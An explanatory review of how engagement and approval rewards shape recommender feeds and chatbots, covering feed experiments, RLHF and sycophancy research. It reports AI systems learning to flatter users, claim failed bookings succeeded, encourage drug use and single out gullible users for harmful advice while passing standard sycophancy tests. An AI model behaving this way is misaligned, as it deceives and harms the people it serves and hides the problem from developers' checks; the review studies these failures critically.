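RL recommenders mostly optimise for what users want at each moment, because a click reflects what someone wants when she clicks. In the paper's main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He dislikes this at first, so the system loses 100 points. But the exposure turns him into a believer, and each later exposure earns the system 100 points. Its total reward is therefore positive over any horizon longer than two steps, even though Bob, before he was exposed, would have wanted the system never to show him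 such content.

Judging by initial preferences would protect Bob. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist when he joined, the same objective would make the system feed him conspiracies for ever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Proposals to model a user's tastes once and then freeze the model have the same problem. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a system that relied on old tastes would poorly serve someone who had developed an interest in politics on her own.

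We can't tell from the mathematics which Bob is right. The same numbers could describe a child who hates piano lessons and is later glad of them, and most people would then side with the later preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one. He wants it to do so, but he would come to hate the life and regret having been motivated to pursue it.

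"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives, including some it introduces for changing preferences. Each either gives the system a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or makes it so cautious that doing nothing is often the best policy. The paper also finds that, under weak conditions, a system that maximises real-time reward always has an incentive to influence users if its horizon is long enough. Shortening the horizon can create other incentives to influence them.

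Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. That seems right for many ordinary cases. A recommender company doesn't need to solve Parfit's problem to decide that it shouldn't turn people into conspiracy theorists to increase watch time. But it does have to decide that some changes are bad, and the designers of engagement metrics have mostly avoided doing so. The same problem arises for chatbots that learn from users' approval.

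### Real users and real systems

All the experiments above used simulated people whose preferences changed because the researchers had programmed them to. Krueger and colleagues emphasise this, and Carroll and colleagues admit that they chose a setting in which RL would learn to change users' preferences. The simulations show that learning algorithms can exploit users whose preferences are easy to change, but they don't measure how easily real people's preferences change.

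Defenders of the argument can reply that it doesn't require users to be very pliable. In the worked example, the provocative item changed half the people who saw it, which is unrealistically high. Over five steps, the item would be worth showing if it changed one in twelve, and over 100 steps, one in 300. These figures assume that the change lasts. If people went back to their old habits after ten steps, the item would have to change about one in 30.

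Another objection is that deployed systems may optimise over too short a period, or learn too poorly, to find such strategies. YouTube's REINFORCE system optimised only a few hours ahead. Kuaishou's retention system optimised over a longer period, but it chose ranking weights rather than individual videos, which gave it much less control over what people saw. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The deep RL used in industry has no such guarantee and has to handle millions of items instead of three sources. Weak learners also did not find the incentive in Krueger and colleagues' simulation.

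This is a good reason to doubt that the RL recommenders described so far had learned to steer individual users through a sequence of opinions. It is a weaker reason to doubt cruder effects, which A/B tests can also favour. Suppose the provocative item permanently changes one person in a hundred. In an A/B test lasting 100 steps, about 6,000 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the extra clicks, and large platforms run tests on far more people than that. Better learners would also weaken the objection, but the incentive would remain because it comes from the reward and the horizon.

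## What field experiments show, and what happens when the objective changes

Critics of engagement-driven feeds often treat three claims as one: that ranking by engagement changes what people see, that what people see changes what they think or feel, and that an RL system learned to cause such changes because they increased its reward, as in the simulations of user tampering. Evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the others. A feed can fill with angry posts without changing anyone's politics, and if it does change them, the system may not have learned to do so for reward. Researchers have tested the first two claims on tens of thousands of real users, but have barely been able to test the third.

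### What engagement ranking shows people

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. The researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension in February 2023. The extension collected the first ten tweets from each user's ranked feed, and the researchers also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

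Tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger than those from the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. If the anger ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time.

The researchers also asked whether users wanted to see tweets like these. Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological one. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. For political tweets, then, the algorithm served tweets that people engaged with but said they wanted less than the chronological ones.

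The study covered a single period, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. It may also understate the algorithm's effect, because people follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and posts from those accounts then appear in the chronological feed too.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, found a similar tilt in the summer of 2023. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Political activists wrote 27% of posts in the algorithmic feed and about 22% in the chronological feed, while news organisations wrote 11% and 27% respectively. The algorithm favoured conservative posts more than liberal ones.

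Facebook's algorithm had a more mixed effect. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and colleagues, reports that people who were moved to a chronological feed saw less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content. The effect of ranking by predicted engagement on what people see therefore varies, and much depends on which responses a company counts and what it penalises.

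The evidence on YouTube is also mixed, and more favourable to the algorithm than its reputation suggests. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one audit that found a filter bubble, mostly for right-leaning users. It also describes an audit of some 800 political channels by Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev, which found that recommendations favoured mainstream channels. Audits like these can't easily separate what YouTube recommends from what the viewer was looking for anyway.

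Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) studied this problem using "counterfactual bots". Each bot first replayed a real user's viewing history so that YouTube would treat it as that user. One bot then kept watching what the user had watched, while others only followed recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material, and the difference was largest for heavy consumers of it. When a bot switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting its partisan history after about 30 videos, though the homepage adjusted more slowly. These results apply to YouTube after it changed its recommendations in 2019. The method also measures exposure but not influence, because bots have no beliefs to change.

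### From the feed to opinions and feelings

The largest experiments on attitudes took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in cooperation with Meta. Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, giving some a chronological feed for three months while the rest kept the usual one. Those with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarization or political attitudes. Researchers also found no effect on attitudes in related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources.

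One problem with these experiments is that Facebook took emergency measures against misinformation around the election. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the ordinary feed used for comparison may therefore have contained less misinformation than usual.

Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site they built to look like YouTube, using real videos and recommendations. They altered the recommendations to be either balanced or slanted, and in some cases increasingly extreme. This had limited effects on people's policy views. The main weakness is that the exposure was brief, so the study can't rule out an effect that builds over months of viewing.

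Two experiments on X did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to read the feeds of 1,256 users during the 2024 campaign and pick out political posts that combined several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, a browser extension moved these posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others. Affective polarization means dislike of the other party's supporters, and researchers often measure it by asking people to rate how warmly they feel towards those supporters from 0 to 100.

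People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* repeats the researchers' comparison of these effects with about three years of change in American attitudes, which makes them sound more durable than the evidence allows, since the final survey came a day after the experiment ended. The warming estimate is also imprecise. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling but not in the final survey.

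Gauthier and colleagues tested X's algorithm as it was. They paid 4,965 active users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions to the right:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% |
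| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Neither party loyalty nor dislike of the other party changed. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift in opinion. Among the 3,759 people who had already been using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on their views.

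### Why the experiments disagree

Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for the last result that may also apply to Meta's experiments. People who tried the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, who would still appear in their feed after they switched the algorithm off. An experiment that takes the algorithm away from long-time users can therefore find no effect even if the algorithm influenced them years ago. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the people who chose a chronological feed, a quarter of the sample, may react differently, and the experiment could not control who had already used the algorithm.

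The experiments also changed different aspects of what people saw. Facebook's chronological feed showed users less uncivil content but more untrustworthy content, and these two changes could have offsetting effects. Piccardi and colleagues changed users' exposure only to posts they expected to polarise people.

Results also depend on what researchers measure and when. People probably change their minds about a current news story more easily than about a party they have disliked for decades. Milli and colleagues asked users how they felt about their political opponents straight after each tweet and found that the ranked feed made these feelings worse by 0.17 standard deviations. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) surveyed people months after changing their feeds and found an effect on affective polarization of only 0.027.

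A simple comparison of two equal groups would need about 43,000 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Researchers need fewer people if they also survey everyone beforehand, as Stray and colleagues did, but most studies can only rule out larger effects.

The evidence suggests that changing a feed for weeks or months can shift political feelings slightly and opinions on current issues somewhat more. It gives little support to the idea that feeds quickly turn moderates into extremists. But these experiments, like a platform's own tests on a small share of its users, would mostly miss changes in what people post.

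### Whether a system learned to do it

The shift in opinion on X doesn't show that an RL system was steering anyone. The ranking code that Twitter published a few months before the experiment used weighted predictions of engagement, with no estimate of later rewards, and ranking of this kind can apparently change opinions.

A direct test would give two similar groups of users different recommenders and compare how each group's opinions changed. Both recommenders would plan ahead, but only one would receive credit for reward gained by changing its users. No company seems to have published such a test. YouTube's SlateQ experiment came fairly close. It compared a ranker that planned ahead with one that didn't, but the engineers reported engagement, not changes in taste.

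In *Understanding or Manipulation* (2022), Zhengbang Zhu and colleagues proposed a way to look for manipulation by recommenders. A recommender may get more clicks by matching users' preferences better or by getting users to choose things they didn't originally favour. The researchers estimated users' initial preferences, trained several algorithms, and checked whether the resulting clicks matched those preferences. Some algorithms achieved high click rates partly by drawing users towards items they had not favoured at first. The choice of training data strongly influenced the result.

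This work used synthetic data and existing datasets, not live users, so it is evidence about what algorithms can do. Like any comparison with initial preferences, the measure would also wrongly count someone who discovers that she loves opera as manipulated.

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) looked for signs of the same thing at Amazon. It tested whether the company's recommender had made it harder over the years for readers to move from one kind of book to another, which would make them more predictable. Using public book ratings from 1998 to 2018, it found that moving had become harder for the readers it could study. But ratings are a small and biased fraction of the data Amazon's system learns from, and the range of books and the people who rate them also changed over that period. The trend fits Russell's argument but gives little reason to prefer it to other explanations.

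Outsiders mostly lack the information they would need to tell whether a system is planning. In the worked example with two items, the sign of planning was that the system gave up clicks at first. To detect this on a real platform, a researcher would need the system's reward, its discount factor, and its predictions for both the items it showed and those it passed over. Evidence that users have changed isn't enough, because short-sighted systems can change them too.

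Browser extensions now let outside researchers run experiments without a platform's permission. The extensions can reorder the posts that a platform sends to a user's computer, but they can't retrain the recommender with a different reward.

### Ranking by what people say they want

If engagement is a poor proxy for what people want to see, platforms could ask them instead. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated and keeping the ten the user most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranked feed.

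The new feed was less partisan and hostile almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets by political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own party. It still contained about as many attacks on the other party. People apparently don't mind hostility when it is aimed at their opponents. A company that optimised for these answers could end up with happier users who hear less from people they disagree with.

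Many tweets had the same rating, so the researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets that were not hostile to political opponents. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side, but the researchers, not the users, decided that hostility was bad. The simulation had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so it can't show what a platform could do with all its posts. Nobody used the new feeds, so it is unknown how much engagement a platform would lose by adopting them.

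Facebook had tried something similar, and engagement did fall. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that the company had surveyed users about whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained a model to predict the answers, and demoted posts it expected people to call bad. The change reduced objectionable content, but people opened Facebook less often. The company then approved a weaker version that did not reduce visits. Through this outer loop of company experiments, Facebook kept the survey-based objective only to the extent that it didn't lower engagement.

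Other changes to feeds have affected engagement to widely varying degrees. In the Meta experiments, a chronological feed reduced time spent by about a fifth on Facebook and a tenth on Instagram. In their preprint, Piccardi and colleagues reported that demoting hostile posts caused no significant loss of engagement. In the published version, according to ScienceBlog, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, though they engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they saw.

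### Ranking for approval across political divides

Another approach, called bridging, favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. X already uses a version of it in Community Notes, where users write corrections to posts and other users rate them. The system predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $i_u$ measures how generous the user is, and $f_u f_n$ measures how well the note matches the user's viewpoint. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the approval that viewpoint doesn't explain, and the system uses it to decide whether to show the note.

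Suppose there are two camps, with $f_u$ equal to 1 for the first and −1 for the second, and that $\mu$ and $i_u$ are zero. Everyone in the first camp rates note A as helpful and nobody in the second does, so the camps' average ratings are 1 and 0. That gives $i_n = 0.5$ and $f_n = 0.5$. Note B averages 0.7 in both camps, so $i_n = 0.7$ and $f_n = 0$. If 80% of raters belong to the first camp, A leads 0.8 to 0.7 on a simple average, but B leads 0.7 to 0.5 on the bridging score.

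Stray and colleagues tested bridging and related ideas with a browser extension that altered what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. One version promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. A fourth added posts that contradicted stereotypes of each party, and a fifth added news from reliable outlets with varied politics.

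Averaged over all five versions, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The phrase "without Sacrificing Engagement" in the paper's full title slightly overstates the result, since use fell on two of the three platforms, though only by seconds a day. Users also reported slightly worse experiences. Their well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not change.

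The researchers planned to examine ten main outcomes. If none had really changed and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual test of significance. The finding on polarization is more believable because Piccardi and colleagues found something similar with a different method. Only two versions significantly affected polarization by themselves, the one that also demoted toxic posts and the one that added news. The version based on predicted approval from both parties did not, though with about 1,400 people the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

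The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw their normal feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking itself, since creators would then have a reason to write for both sides. That seems plausible, but creators could also learn to imitate whatever the classifier rewards.

William Brady and colleagues went further and controlled the whole feed. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), they recruited people to use the social network Bluesky for eight weeks around the 2024 election, with an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or one that gave less weight to politically extreme users. The engagement-based feed amplified moral outrage and toxic political content. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut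 exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that giving politically extreme users less weight reduced this amplification without making people enjoy the platform less.

Enjoyment is closer to what users want than time spent is, but a company would also want to know how much time users spent. Before the experiment, the journal's referees warned that participants would be using new, anonymous accounts without their friends, and that the planned sample was too small to detect the effects on attitudes that they expected from earlier studies. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what a feed shows than about how it changes people.

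### "Not interested" and other controls

Platforms can also let users correct the feed themselves, for example with a "not interested" button like X's. Two studies of YouTube's controls reached very different conclusions about how well they work.

In 2022 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published a study of more than 20,000 volunteers who used its browser extension. Mozilla estimated that YouTube's "Not interested" button prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations. "Don't recommend channel" was the most effective option, preventing 43%. Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick (2024) instead used automated accounts to watch many videos on one topic and then test ways of removing that topic from the recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage, more than any other method they tried, but had little effect on the recommendations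 beside a video.

The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly and watched nothing else in the meantime, whereas real people press it occasionally and keep watching. A system that learns from both button presses and viewing will therefore receive far more evidence from viewing. If someone rejects celebrity gossip once and then clicks on it three times that week, a recommender optimised for engagement will tend to give more weight to the clicks.

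Controls also depend on people knowing about them. Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed 300 American YouTube users and found that 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. People who do use such a button can remove their political opponents' content as easily as clickbait, so it can narrow a feed in the same way as ranking by stated preference.

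## User approval as reward: chatbots, 2017 to 2026

Recommenders record thousands of clicks and views but only an occasional explicit judgment, such as when a user presses a "not interested" button. Chatbot developers started with explicit judgments. They paid people to choose the better of two answers and trained their systems to write more answers like the chosen ones. Some later added ordinary users' ratings and habits to the reward.

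### From comparisons to a reward

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced its modern form in 2017, when they used people's choices between short video clips to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. OpenAI then applied it to language models, which write text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. The usual procedure has four steps:

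1. Developers take a language model that has learned from a huge amount of text and train it further on examples of good answers. This is supervised learning.
2. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and RL makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

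If two answers have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

A 1-point lead corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons, and a 3-point lead to winning 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

In the last step, the language model's policy $\pi$ maximises the average of

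$$r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ is the answer and $\pi_0$ is the model before RL. The second term penalises the policy for making an answer much more likely than it was at the start. Developers need this penalty because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of answer that people compared, and it may give high scores to strange text that nobody would like.

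The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on her business plan. The starting model gives a frank answer 80% of the time and a flattering one 20% of the time. Raters prefer the flattering answer in 73% of comparisons, which makes its reward 1 point higher. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained model flatters her 40% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.2, it flatters her 97% of the time, even though raters preferred the frank answer in 27% of comparisons.

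RLHF in this form is close to a contextual bandit problem. Each request gets one answer and one score, and the score doesn't depend on what the user does later.

### Raters and users

Unlike people clicking on a feed, paid raters judge answers to other people's questions and follow written instructions, which can tell them to prefer a correct answer to a pleasant one. The model also has no information about the rater who will judge its answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model can therefore exploit only weaknesses that raters share on average.

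Raters share some weaknesses. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead raters about factual and coding questions.

Ratings differ less from clicks when they come from users. A thumbs-up is free to the company, but the user has just described her problem and may want to hear that she is right. If the chatbot stores earlier conversations, it also has a record of what she likes. If the reward is whether she keeps talking or comes back, as with a video feed, it hardly differs from clicks.

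### Chai's longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app where millions of people a day talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its users' behaviour in place of paid raters. The simplest reward model learned to predict whether the user would send another message after a given reply. Another predicted whether the user would press the button that asks for a different reply.

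For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app sent the one with the highest predicted engagement, with no RL step. Selection alone can still change the chatbot's behaviour a good deal. If one reply in ten ends with a teasing question and the reward model ranks those replies highest, users will see one $1 - 0.9^4 = 34\%$ of the time. With 16 replies, that rises to 81%. Chai found that going from 4 replies to 16 lengthened conversations by about another 14%, but stayed with 4 because extra replies cost more to generate and keep users waiting.

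In its best tests, the method made conversations up to 70% longer. A separate 30-day experiment compared three reward models with no reward model, using new users:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

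These are relative changes, so if 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the combined reward would raise that to about 13%. The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points, so the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Both rewards clearly raised retention more than the one in the first row, which lengthened conversations the most.

Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo showed a similar pattern. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that the people who had the longest sessions with Zo had fewer sessions. This is only a correlation, and some people may have satisfied their curiosity in one session.

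Chai's figures come from the company's own unfinished paper, which gives some results as "X%". Still, live tests with at least 10,000 new users per group are good evidence that choosing replies for engagement increases engagement. The tests don't show whether users were better off. Rewarding continued chatting also means that every goodbye counts as a failure. If a user says goodnight after a comforting reply, that reply goes into the training data as an example of what to avoid.

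### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), one user reported that the model replied "I am so proud of you" when told that the user had stopped taking medication and begun a spiritual awakening.

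OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and decides how much weight to give each. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

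The weights matter here much as they do in X's feed. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the ratings signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 1, the flattering answer gets the higher total once the weight on ratings exceeds 0.5, even though it scores lower on the main signal.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision. User approval was part of both the reward and the A/B test, so the test was poorly suited to catching the problem.

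By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The statement also promised tests for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when A/B test results were good.

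This episode is some of the best evidence that using user approval as a reward has changed how a widely used system treats people. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up data. The episode also isn't a clear case of user tampering, because flattery can earn a good rating without changing the user.

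### Targeting the users who can be manipulated

Williams and colleagues studied what might happen if a company went further and trained a chatbot almost entirely on user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to make well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

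They tested four situations. In one, users asked for help with an addiction or a violent urge and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the last, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

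The chatbot almost always behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it was behaving harmfully in all four settings. It encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of smoking and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

Not all users reward bad advice, so the researchers reduced the share who did in the therapy-like setting. When only 2% of users did, the chatbot learned to recognise these users, who were described as gullible or dependent, from what it was told about them. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else good advice.

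Even a small minority of users can make it rewarding for a chatbot to treat them differently. Suppose 98% of users approve only of good advice and 2% approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice gets approval 98% of the time, while one that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it likes gets approval 100% of the time. The second policy has the higher reward however small the minority is, although a smaller minority gives the chatbot fewer chances to learn it.

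The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in safety training had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful-looking conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely detected the effects of the harmful training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were no worse than the original model's.

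All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what those users would reward. They argue that the result matters if even a few real people rate answers this way, which is plausible. The result shows that RL can find such people if they exist, but it does not show how many there are or how well a developer using several reward signals would contain the problem.

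The smoking scenario comes closest to user tampering. When the chatbot persuaded the simulated user to act, the user had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic. They also tried rewarding the chatbot over conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm. Most of their results therefore concern exploiting users' existing weaknesses over one or two exchanges, rather than slowly creating new ones.

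### Do people go back to a chatbot that flatters them?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute, choosing posts where readers had voted that the writer was wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

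The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

Part of that gap may reflect a dislike of criticism, since no group talked to a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. Of these, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, and they tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. The rest preferred something else, so a company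 could satisfy many people without flattery.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day. Users of the sycophantic version became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They spent no less time with other people, but they rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version. A company that measured only users' opinions of the chatbot would have missed this small difference, because users consistently found the sycophantic version more helpful.

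A four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues, summarised in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), found no significant differences between the conditions assigned to participants. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they may have used it more because they were lonely. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some ChatGPT users who stopped trusting its praise and others who said its validation had helped them.

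Flattery probably makes people come back, but this conclusion combines two kinds of evidence. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return without tracking whether they did, while Chai tracked returns but didn't measure flattery.

### Open and covert persuasion

A chatbot that wins approval by agreeing with people mostly strengthens views they already hold. Other experiments have tested whether chatbots can change people's views.

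Chatbots can shift people's political views when the conversation is openly about the issue. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on studies in which a short chat moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar chats moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. About a third of the effect remained after a month in the United States, and about half in Britain. The chatbots persuaded people mainly by being polite and offering evidence, some of it false.

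Newer models are even more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that the AI changed views by about 5 points more than these experts and also got people to give more real money to charity.

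People in these experiments had agreed to discuss the issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

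Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political debate.

A likely reason the covert chatbot was weak is that economic policy seldom comes up when people want a recipe or help with an email, so it had few chances to argue. Secrecy itself probably wasn't the cause, because *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were less persuaded if they first saw a card disclosing the chatbot's intent and exact instructions. The card had this effect on all 60 issues tested, but a simple label had little effect.

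Tadepalli argues more broadly, from the evidence up to November 2026, that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared in real politics. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise thinks that turning this power into real influence may be harder than it looks.

The eight-week result is reassuring about hidden political campaigning, but it is weaker evidence about chatbots that learn from approval. The covert chatbot argued against its users, whereas rewarding a system for approval tends to favour agreement. It also followed fixed instructions, while an RL system could try many approaches and keep whatever worked. People also choose to discuss their quarrels and worries with chatbots, which gives a chatbot far more opportunities to influence their opinion of a partner than of a tax.

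### What developers say they optimise

In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* said that the company does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. The company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

Return visits are a better measure than conversation length, which would penalise a quick, correct answer. But people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment were more willing to return to a chatbot that had wrongly taken their side. A company therefore can't tell from return visits whether its chatbot is useful or merely flattering, just as Kuaishou couldn't tell from them why people reopened its app.

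Revenue affects the choice too. When a user on a fixed subscription talks for an extra hour, the company's computing costs rise but its revenue doesn't. If the company sells advertising, the extra hour gives it more time to show ads. Developers can rely less on user approval when chatbots carry out tasks, because they can check the result. In Williams and colleagues' booking scenario, a reward based on whether the ticket existed would have removed the benefit of lying about it.

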